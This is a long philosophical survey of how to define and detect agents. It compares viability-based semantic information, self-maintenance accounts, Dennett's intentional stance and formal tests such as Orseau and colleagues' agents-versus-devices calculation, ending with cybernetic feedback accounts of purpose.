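Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify which state a system is in. The more states the system could plausibly be in, the higher its entropy. Very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, about one in 2^46,000,000 by one estimate. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, and it does not distinguish a human from a rhinoceros.

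Next, we scramble the correlations. Suppose that the system *X* and the environment *Y* start with the joint distribution *p*(*x*₀, *y*₀). We replace this with *p*(*x*₀)*p*(*y*₀), which leaves each side as common in each state as before but removes any connection between them. Then we let both versions run under the same laws until τ and compare the results:

$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau})$$

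This difference is the viability value of the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate it with three cases. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, they are no more likely to have crumbled to dust, so the information has almost no value. Hurricanes depend on a flow of energy from warm sea to cold air, but if we move them to other places with warm sea and cool air, they will be about as intact an hour later as if we had left them alone. By contrast, if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within the year.

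The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it would do better with no information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this as a way for a system to misrepresent the world. But this makes misrepresentation depend on how the system's information affects it on average, not on any single state. They define the content of a state as the probabilities of different surroundings given that state, after all useless correlations are removed. If a frog occasionally snaps at lead pellets, pellets are just one of the less likely things in that distribution, and it is unclear in what sense the frog has made a mistake.

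The last step is to find out how much of the information matters. Instead of scrambling everything, we can blur the environment with a function φ that treats some of its states as identical. The semantic information is the smallest amount that preserves the original viability:

$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\varphi}\, I(X_0;\varphi(Y_0)) \quad \text{such that} \quad V(\hat{p}^{\varphi}_{X_\tau}) = V(p_{X_\tau})$$

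Kolchinsky and Wolpert give an example with five locations in a row, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, moves towards it, and can eat it from one location away. It starves after five steps without eating. The agent has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about where the food is. But if the food is in any of the three central locations, the agent can eat it immediately, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. Only about 1.37 of the bits are therefore semantic information.

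Scrambling all 2.32 bits of information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, because the agent then starves in 6 of the 25 combinations of food location and agent destination, and the model assigns death 100 bits of entropy of its own. A version that moves away from food has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but that information lowers its viability by 13.7 bits.

These examples concern information that the system has at the start. For information that arrives later, as with a swimming bacterium, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the *transfer entropy*, which is how much the environment's current state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when the system's current state is already known.

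### A forager with a faulty sensor

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated forager. It crosses a square field at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It heads for any food within its sensing radius *R* and collects any within a smaller radius *r*. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime. The researchers reduced the sensor's accuracy in 200 steps and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each step.

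At first this made almost no difference, but beyond a certain point lifetimes fell sharply. The threshold depends only on the forager's geometry:

$$T_c = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{\arcsin(r/R)}$$

In the main simulations, the sensing radius was four times the collecting radius, which puts the threshold at about 3.6 bits per detection. With that much information, a forager's heading is off by at most 14.5 degrees in either direction, so it will still pass close enough to collect the food, and more precision barely helps. The threshold was the same at six speeds and under four ways of searching for food.

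*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the same approach to a model of a planet's biosphere. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in that model and in networks of coupled oscillators. Few people would call a network of oscillators an agent, so a threshold is not enough to identify an agent.

These applications also raise the question of who decides what counts as viability. Sowinski and colleagues say that it comes from the system's own dynamics, unlike a goal assigned by an outsider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, more cautiously, say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope it can eventually be derived objectively. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) shows how much freedom this leaves by defining the "viability" of a molecular communication channel as the maximum amount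 of information it can carry. That is the engineer's goal, since a channel does not fall apart when it carries less. If an observer chooses the viability function, the measure therefore depends on the observer too.

### Choosing a boundary by its results

The measure also depends on where we draw the boundary between system and environment, which timescale we consider and how likely we take each starting state to be. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples use an hour for hurricanes and a year for birds. For humans, they suggest anything from a tenth of a second, about our fastest reaction time, to a century. (Some philosophers conclude from choices like these that agency is always relative to a reference frame.)

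Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose trying many boundaries, timescales and starting distributions and keeping those that give the largest amount or value of semantic information. The higher a system scores, the more it would count as an agent. This is an attractive way to look for unfamiliar agents, because we wouldn't need to know what the system is made of, which parts are its sensors or whether it has anything like a brain. They say their measure applies as well to a sample from an alien planet as to a rock.

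However, the result depends on which quantity we maximise. Suppose a hundred birds hide food in a hundred separate forests. The entropies of independent systems add, so the information is worth a hundred times as much to all the birds together as to one bird. A search for the highest value would therefore identify all hundred birds as a single agent. One solution is to divide the value by the total amount of information. This ratio is about 9.5 for the food-seeker in the row of five locations, and it would be the same for a hundred such food-seekers together. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define this ratio but leave open which measure is best for finding agents.

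The search would also be very hard to do. Scrambling requires many copies of the system or a reliable simulation of it, and nobody has either for an unfamiliar organism. Even for their simple forager, Sowinski and colleagues had to ignore most of the variables and consider only the nearest piece of food, the forager's direction and whether it had a target. In practice, an explorer would have to try something cruder, such as the "poke it and look for a response" method of searching for life that Bartlett and colleagues mention.

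Perturbing a system also avoids a problem with purely statistical measures, which can show that one thing predicts another but not that it causes it. A falling barometer, for example, helps to predict a storm but doesn't cause it. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, a perturbation study from 2026, distinguishes the ability to predict a system from the ability to affect it, and measures how reliably an intervention on one side of a boundary reaches the other. The study leaves viability to future work, so its measure could identify where influence crosses a boundary but not whether the system benefits.

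In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (2018), Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia doubt that an agent has one fixed boundary. They criticise the 2009 conditions for defining the individual first and only then asking how it interacts with its environment. Their model has three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. They measure how integrated each group of units is by how much it loses when cut in two. When the motor strongly influences the sensor, these two units form the most integrated group, but they are almost insensitive to the environment. When the influence is weak, the most integrated group is all three units. At intermediate strengths, the boundary moves back and forth, which they propose as a sign of agency. The moving boundary captures something about how a blind person's cane can become part of how they sense the world, but nothing in the model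 can die. The researchers later evolved a version to seek light, a goal they chose for it.

### Whose variables are they?

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate what a system does from what an observer reads into it. Any system of molecules has too many details to track, so a biologist summarises them in a few variables, such as a cell's distance from the nearest food. Horibe and Suzuki argue that some systems also summarise their own details. In a cell, the rules by which molecules react determine which differences between them have any effect. The resulting variables then constrain what the molecules do next. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, but do not mean that it overrides the laws of physics.

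The distance to food is an observer's variable in this sense. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, a bacterium has no access to its movements through space. It detects only rises and falls in concentration. The activity of its receptors is a better candidate for a variable of its own, because it affects when the bacterium tumbles.

Horibe and Suzuki then define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state it ends up in. One of their examples is *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen becomes scarce. If the oxygen does not run out, there is a gap. An agent regulates itself to keep such gaps small enough to survive. The external gap is the difference between how the system works and the observer's model of it. A simple wheeled robot with light sensors wired to its motors can look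 as if it wants to reach a lamp, though this goal may exist only in the observer's model.

Horibe and Suzuki require an agent to do more than form its own variables. They accept that some neural networks form their own variables when they compress images into a few numbers, but people chose the objective that the compression serves. They call this structural self-organisation and contrast it with teleological self-organisation, in which the constraints come from the system's own regulation, as in living things. The distinction depends on telling the system's variables from the observer's, and they concede that observers still have to discover the system's variables. An experimenter could at least change a proposed variable and see whether the rest of the cell responds. The temperature response is less useful for showing that an individual cell sets its own goals, because by their account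 evolution weakened the response in bacteria for which temperature no longer predicted oxygen.

### A chess program, a rescuer and a flame

A chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate and adapts to its opponent's moves, but losing does not damage it. Barandiaran and colleagues say we should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside. On their view, the program is not an agent because winning is its programmers' goal. This view is consistent, but it means a bacterium is an agent while a chess program that can beat every human is not.

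Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, a game-playing program's information can become semantic without any change in how the program plays. Suppose that the organisers of a tournament crush the computer of any program that loses. The program's information about the board now helps to keep the computer intact, so it counts as semantic. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer would not change, because the computer's parts still do not sustain one another.

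*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. A mother who runs into a burning house, throws her child to safety and dies is clearly acting as an agent, yet her action destroys the system that performs it. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that agents also act to maintain habits or a coherent way of living, and that a mother who let her child burn might no longer be the person she had been. However, the mother who saves her child also loses her habits and character when she dies.

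A better reply is that self-maintenance explains how an agent with these abilities came to exist, and that she can then use them for other ends. This would require changing the 2009 definition, which says that a system is an agent *for a particular coupling* only if its changes to that coupling help to maintain the system. The rescue is less of a problem for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. The amount of semantic information includes information that harms the system, so the mother's knowledge of where her child was would count. But its viability value would be negative, like that of the mutant bacterium's information about food.

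A candle flame poses the opposite problem, because it looks like the network of interdependent processes that Barandiaran and colleagues require. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, the heat vaporises it, and the burning vapour produces more heat. If any of these processes stops, so do the others. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the flame does not regulate its interaction with the wax and air. It shrinks when wax runs short, but only because less fuel makes a smaller flame. This reply is plausible, but it relies on the distinction between conditions and ordinary variables, which they admit is partly up to the modeller.

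Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish agents from "passive" structures that appear wherever the conditions are right, such as the rolling currents in a fluid heated from below. A flame seems to be passive too, since flames swapped between similar candles would burn just as well. But the same test gives a different result for hurricanes if we consider a different range of surroundings. Suppose that the warm water could be in either of two places and that each hurricane starts over the warm water. If we scramble the correlation between the positions of the hurricanes and the warm water, half of the hurricanes will be over cold water and will weaken within a few days. A search for the starting distribution that makes information most valuable would favour cases like this, so it could make a hurricane look like an agent.

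### Why the bacterium passes and the thermostat fails

The thermostat fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. Its metal strip does not need the heater to keep existing, and the temperature it maintains is a standard set by someone else. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, its information about the room has almost no value to it, since a thermostat that turns the heater on at random will last about as long. This could change if we count the whole house as the system and the weather as its environment. A working thermostat can keep the pipes from bursting in winter, so the house would have some semantic information.

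The bacterium is an agent on both accounts, even if it has learned nothing in its lifetime. For Kolchinsky and Wolpert, the same cell would be much less of an agent in a broth with plenty of food everywhere than in a food gradient, because scrambling its information about its surroundings would hardly affect its survival in the broth.

Barandiaran and colleagues' verdict is limited in a different way, because it covers only bacteria whose chemotaxis depends on their metabolism. They require an agent to regulate its behaviour as a whole, and they say that a subsystem whose norm is fixed regardless of the agent's current state acts on the agent like an outside constraint. The receptors of *E. coli* come close to this when they guide the cell towards alpha-methylaspartate, which it can barely use as fuel. By this standard, the swimming may be something that happens to the bacterium, as a tremor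 happens to a person.

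## Agents as systems best explained by goals and beliefs

Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's circuits can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will pick a sensible move. On the interpretive view of agency, a system is an agent when attributing goals and beliefs to it is a good way to predict and explain what it does. The system doesn't need to have learned anything, and it doesn't matter whether failure would destroy it.

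The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if filled with liquid helium, because it wasn't designed for that. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as rational. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to observe, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

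The strategy works for people, most animals and some machines. Dennett even applies it to a clam that keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

Dennett thinks beliefs are perfectly objective, not a matter of taste, although we can discern them only by trying to predict a system's behaviour from its supposed goals and beliefs and seeing how well that works. He compares this strategy with astrology. If horoscopes predicted some people's lives, we could call those people "astrological systems", but no such people are known.

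### Patterns that are really there

Dennett returned to the question of objectivity in *Real Patterns* (1991), using six rectangles of 900 black and white dots. One program printed them all by drawing five black bars and adding different amounts of random noise. Sending an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise has changed only nine dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions, at about ten bits each, is much shorter. With enough noise, the list of exceptions cancels out the saving, and in one of the rectangles no bars are visible. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

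He then applies the criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. Whether a square is on at the next step depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. With enough squares, one could build a configuration that plays chess. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of squares for hundreds of thousands of steps, or could predict White's next move by working out the best one in their head. The second method sometimes fails, because the configuration may play badly or stray squares may drift in and break it, but it saves nearly all the work.

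On this account, an interpretation that doesn't help anyone predict anything is wrong. Dennett allows that two different interpretations may both be right. Suppose Brown and Jones each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to Ella. They usually make the same predictions but sometimes disagree, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster. If both do well in the long run and there is no pattern in their errors that either could use to improve, Dennett thinks that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

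### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, is a system described by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An "agent" is a system described by the goal it pursues. They imagine an observer who has a long list of possible rules and a list of possible goals, and who gives each item a weight before seeing anything. The observer then asks how probable the system's actions would be, given its inputs, under each list as a whole:

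$$M_d = \sum_{d} w_d\,P(\text{actions} \mid \text{rule } d), \qquad M_g = \sum_{u} w_u\,P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal } u)$$

If the observer starts by thinking that devices and agents are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A goal-seeker aims for one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it, but makes errors at some unknown rate. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ fixed rules for responding to them.

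Suppose the triangle is moving up a corridor. It goes up four more squares, meets a wall, turns right, and continues right to the magenta balloon, which it reaches on its ninth move. If each move was the only one on the shortest route, the probability of nine correct moves in a row, averaged over all possible error rates, is 1/10. The magenta balloon is one of four equally weighted goals, so *M*<sub>g</sub> is at least 1/40.

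The device list starts with no idea what the triangle does in each situation and learns as it goes. With an empty square ahead and "up" as the last move, it gives another "up" a probability of 1/4 the first time, then 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, which multiply to 1/35. The wall is a new situation, so the right turn gets 1/4. The next three moves to the right get 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, or 1/20 together. The balloon is new as well, so the last move gets 1/4. Multiplying these together gives an *M*<sub>d</sub> of 1/11,200, and therefore:

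$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) \geq \frac{1/40}{1/40 + 1/11{,}200} \approx 0.996$$

Under the device explanation, each new situation requires a guess about what the triangle will do, whereas a single goal explains the whole route. Repetition favours the device explanation. If the triangle keeps circling, the same few situations recur, and the device explanation soon predicts every move. A goal explains the circling poorly, because many of the moves lead away from whichever balloon is supposed to be the goal.

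The actual experiments gave the following results. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of *M*<sub>d</sub> or *M*<sub>g</sub>, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Probability of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
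| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

These verdicts mostly match what a person would say, but two depend heavily on what the observer allows for. For the triangle that changed goals, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent list that lets goals switch. Without switching, the triangle's agent score was 92.14 and it would have counted as a device. The wall-follower might have scored better as an agent if "stay near a wall" had been on the list of goals.

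The test is also limited because it compares only two explanations. For the random triangle, guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation. Because the test doesn't include that option, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. An observer who weights rules only by their length, ignoring how long they take to run, can describe any agent as a device by writing a planning program and adding the goal. The agent explanation's advantage can then never exceed the length of the planning program. Penalising slow programs restores the difference, but because the agent explanation isn't penalised for its planning, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by doubling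 the penalty for the length of a goal, which is reasonable, but data couldn't settle whether it is the right correction.

The test does not depend on whether a system is flexible inside. One example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which is entirely reactive and can play well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

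### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems can be interpreted as pursuing a goal. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer imagines an environment, which represents what the system believes, and a success signal hidden from the system, which represents what it wants. This interpretation is allowed if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The test doesn't depend on the system's real environment, so the beliefs may be wildly false.

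Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because we can imagine an environment where no policy ever succeeds. All policies are equally good there, so even a stone's policy is optimal.

An obvious response is to require an environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every deterministic system and for no others. A policy that chooses at random between two actions can't do better than one that always takes the better action, so it is never the only optimal policy. To see why a deterministic system always has such an environment, take a thermostat that follows its table exactly, and imagine a world in which any temperature can follow any other. Every minute somebody tosses a coin, and heads counts as success. If the thermostat ever departs from its table, the tossing stops for good. Only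 a thermostat that always follows the table is certain to get heads eventually, so its policy is the only optimal one. It behaves as though it believed that doing anything else would be disastrous.

This result counts against the idea that agents are a special class because only their behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. McGregor and colleagues describe it as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say that it calls into question whether the approach in *Agents and Devices* could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

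I think that goes too far as a criticism of Orseau and colleagues, whose test never depended on other systems having no interpretation. The test compares whether goals or rules are the more probable explanation of a system's behaviour. The coin-tossing world has the thermostat's entire table written into it, so describing the goal takes at least as long as describing the rule. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank interpretations and suspect that this kind would rarely, if ever, be useful. Their theorem does rule out a sharp boundary based on whether an interpretation exists, but systems still differ by degrees in how much an interpretation shortens the description.

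Their framework also shows how closely belief and desire are tied together. Suppose that a system's first move leads, with a probability of 0.9, to a situation X in which it has already succeeded, and otherwise to a situation Y in which it hasn't. The two look identical. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. A system that cares only about succeeding at least once should always choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in Y. It therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y, though anyone watching should bet nine to one on X. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update a system's attributed beliefs in this way, as if it had not yet succeeded. (Virgo and colleagues use a similar kind of interpretation in a theorem about whether regulators must have models.)

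### The choices behind a verdict

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes. It starts from the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues but divides them into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. It argues that each condition depends on such a choice.

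The boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how they use it. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and its best policy can depend on which we choose. Abel and colleagues grant that this condition may seem different from the others, because drawing a boundary partly means choosing which system to ask about, so two people who draw it differently can get different answers without disagreeing.

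A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues cite a method by Kenton and colleagues for finding agents in a causal model, and the result can change with the variables in the model. But some sets of variables are worse than others. For example, a model that leaves out the wrecking ball can't be used to work out that the wall would have stayed up if the ball hadn't hit it.

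The argument that any system can be described as having goals and beliefs is most convincing for goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of 20°C, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If we say that a system gets no reward whatever it does, then anything it does is optimal. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict what the system will do.

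Adaptation raises the same problem as Kagan and colleagues' classes. A policy that assigns one action to each input adapts in one sense, because its output changes with its input, but not in another, because the assignment never changes. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on "arbitrary commitments". This combines three claims: that we can't decide whether a system is an agent without making a choice, that different choices lead to different answers, and that nothing favours one choice over another. Their examples support the first two claims, at least for many systems, but don't establish the third.

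The comparison with physics doesn't support the last claim either. Whether a train hits the buffers doesn't depend on the reference frame, even though its speed does. Observers in different frames can also convert each other's measurements, and nobody considers it arbitrary to measure a train's speed relative to the track. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate. If a principle like that is defensible, it can rule out treating a rock as an agent whose goal is to convince us that it is a rock.

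Millhouse (2021) proposes a related principle. He measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a certain pattern by the length of the program needed to do it, and argues that a pattern is well instantiated when that program is short. The length depends on the programming language, but changing the language can add no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. If treating a chess computer as wanting to win saves millions of bits, no ordinary programming language will eliminate that saving, whereas almost any change of language might eliminate a saving of three bits from treating a thermostat as wanting 20°C.

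Frame-dependence therefore seems to matter a lot for borderline cases and very little for clear ones. Some remains even in clear cases, because Ella's two interpreters could both have short descriptions that work. But they disagree about which beliefs she has, and neither has reason to doubt that she is an agent.

### Perspective and causes

A feature can be both relative and objective, which weakens Kagan and colleagues' objection that frame-dependence would make agency a matter of perspective. Whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it, but people still die from being wrong about it. Similarly, once we fix the lists and weights in Orseau and colleagues' test, the probability it assigns to a trajectory isn't up to us.

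A harder version of the objection is that an observer with enough computing power would never need the intentional stance. Dennett considers this in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. He imagines Martians who can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index days in advance by following particles, without treating brokers as having beliefs. If they don't need to attribute beliefs to us, perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as we are. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. For instance, they wouldn't notice that a broker could have placed the same order by phone or by email with the same effect on the price, since the two involve completely different movements of particles.

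List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a more realist version of the view. For List, our need for the intentional stance to explain a system is evidence that it is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes the system an agent. This fully answers Kagan and colleagues, but leaves open what agency consists of. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for example, proposes that it is the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently.

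Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that predicting behaviour is different from finding its causes. A theory that treats beliefs and desires only as aids to prediction can't explain how a mental process causes anything, and in particular how an action starts. They also worry that observers tend to ignore what their own theory can't explain. They distinguish four ascending levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. In their view, most work based on the intentional stance starts from the lowest level. The version of the triangle test with changing goals reaches the second level.

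Dennett anticipated part of this objection. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has also found a causal power, because varying it makes a difference to what happens. A restaurant sign saying "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour. List uses a similar test. My intention to vote "yes" causes my arm to go up if I wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it with the intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of my brain is a worse explanation, because many other brain states would have raised the arm too.

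This is a good reply to the claim that goals and beliefs can't be causes, but it doesn't provide the mechanism that Ohmura and colleagues want. That mechanism matters when circumstances change. In the discussion of jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, asked why a system we have predicted well from its goals should remain predictable in situations unlike any we have observed. jbkjr replied that we can require our predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that explaining why they would hold takes further assumptions about how the system works.

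### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up its answers. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Someone typing to it would think they were talking to an intelligent person, but Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and the intelligence behind its answers belongs entirely to the programmers.

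Block argued against the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaving in the right way, but we could make the same argument about agency by having the table control a robot. The robot would avoid obstacles, find its charger and apologise when it stepped on someone's foot, all by looking up what to do next. The table also covers circumstances that never arise, so we can't exclude the robot by asking what it would have done in them. Both the triangle test and the framework of McGregor and colleagues use only inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish the robot from an agent that works out what to do.

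One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even if a person could type only ten different things at each of a hundred turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, who asked whether the machine would think if it did exist, but it does help an observer. If something the size of a suitcase talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we bring up, it can't be relying on a complete table, so its behaviour is much better evidence of how it works inside than Block's example suggests.

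Someone who defines agency by successful interpretation can also accept the consequence and call the machine an agent. Dennett's criterion seems to require this, at least until the table runs out after an hour. Calling the machine an agent is easier to accept than saying it thinks, because it reliably steers its surroundings towards recognisable ends. But discovering the table would then make no difference to the verdict, which is awkward. List's version handles this better. If our need for the intentional stance is only evidence of agency, finding a table inside the machine could outweigh it.

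### Two cases near the edge

Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, though a very modest one. Orseau and colleagues, following him, put it on a "knife edge" between device and agent, because saying that it starts heating when the temperature is below the setting is about as simple as saying that it tries to keep the temperature close to the setting. A stone in flight is more clearly not an agent, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained.

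Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should have excluded thermostats. He would allow explanations by thoughts and wants only when they unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal may stalk, dig or steal depending on where it is, and these episodes may have nothing in common except that each is likely to get it food. But if an animal feeds only by waving its tentacles and bringing them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, that one rule covers all of its feeding, and a desire for food explains nothing more. A thermostat fails Bennett's condition for the same reason. The condition seems to me an improvement, because it specifies what the intentional stance has to add before we are entitled to use it.

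A single mechanical rule explains the behaviour of *E. coli*, as one does for Bennett's tentacled animal, even though *E. coli* pursues more than one nutrient. The cell puts off its next tumble when more attractant binds to its receptors. This rule also explains the cell's response to alpha-methylaspartate, which a desire for food can explain only if the cell also mistakenly believes that the chemical is food. Because the cell also always responds in the same way, it probably isn't an agent by Bennett's standard. Dennett, who includes clams, could hardly exclude it, since "they go where the food is" is an excellent summary for someone who wants to know where a million cells will be in ten minutes.

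The theorem of McGregor and colleagues implies that some goal and set of beliefs would make a thermostat's behaviour uniquely optimal, because a thermostat is deterministic. *E. coli* tumbles in random directions, so no goal could make its behaviour uniquely optimal among all possible policies. We should probably compare a system only with others that have similar limitations. Otherwise, thermostats would be better candidates for agency than bacteria, which would be odd.

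McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, he must take the second exit to get home, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him home a quarter of the time, and no other strategy available to him does as well. A bacterium that can't sense the direction of food and remembers only the last four seconds may be in a similar position.

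## Agents as systems that respond to the consequences of their actions

On the feedback view of agency, a system is an agent when the effects of its actions guide what it does next, as when a warmer room makes a thermostat stop heating. An observer can test for this by disturbing whatever the system seems to be aiming at, or changing what its actions do, and seeing how it responds. The test doesn't require tracing the system's ancestry or waiting to see whether failure destroys it.

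### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to wartime work on a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does move towards one, and it is guided by negative feedback, which means that the remaining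 error, here the gap between its course and the ship, controls its movements in a way that reduces the error.

A snake striking at a frog moves too fast to correct its strike on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues list the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog has to start the strike, but only some purposeful behaviour is corrected by such signals all the way to the goal.

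A machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots, detects a bigger error on the other side and swings back even further. Nahas recounts that Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth, a physiologist, whether any patients did the same. He immediately named a tremor that often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches the mouth. This comparison led the three to propose that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

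In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that their definitions were far too loose. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a boulder "behaves" whenever a sheep walks past it. They also leave "correlation" undefined, so a stone that rolls downhill could count as purposeful because it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the valley floor. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without referring to human purposes. A torpedo's run may end at a ship, on the seabed or in an explosion, and we call the ship its goal because we know what the navy wanted.

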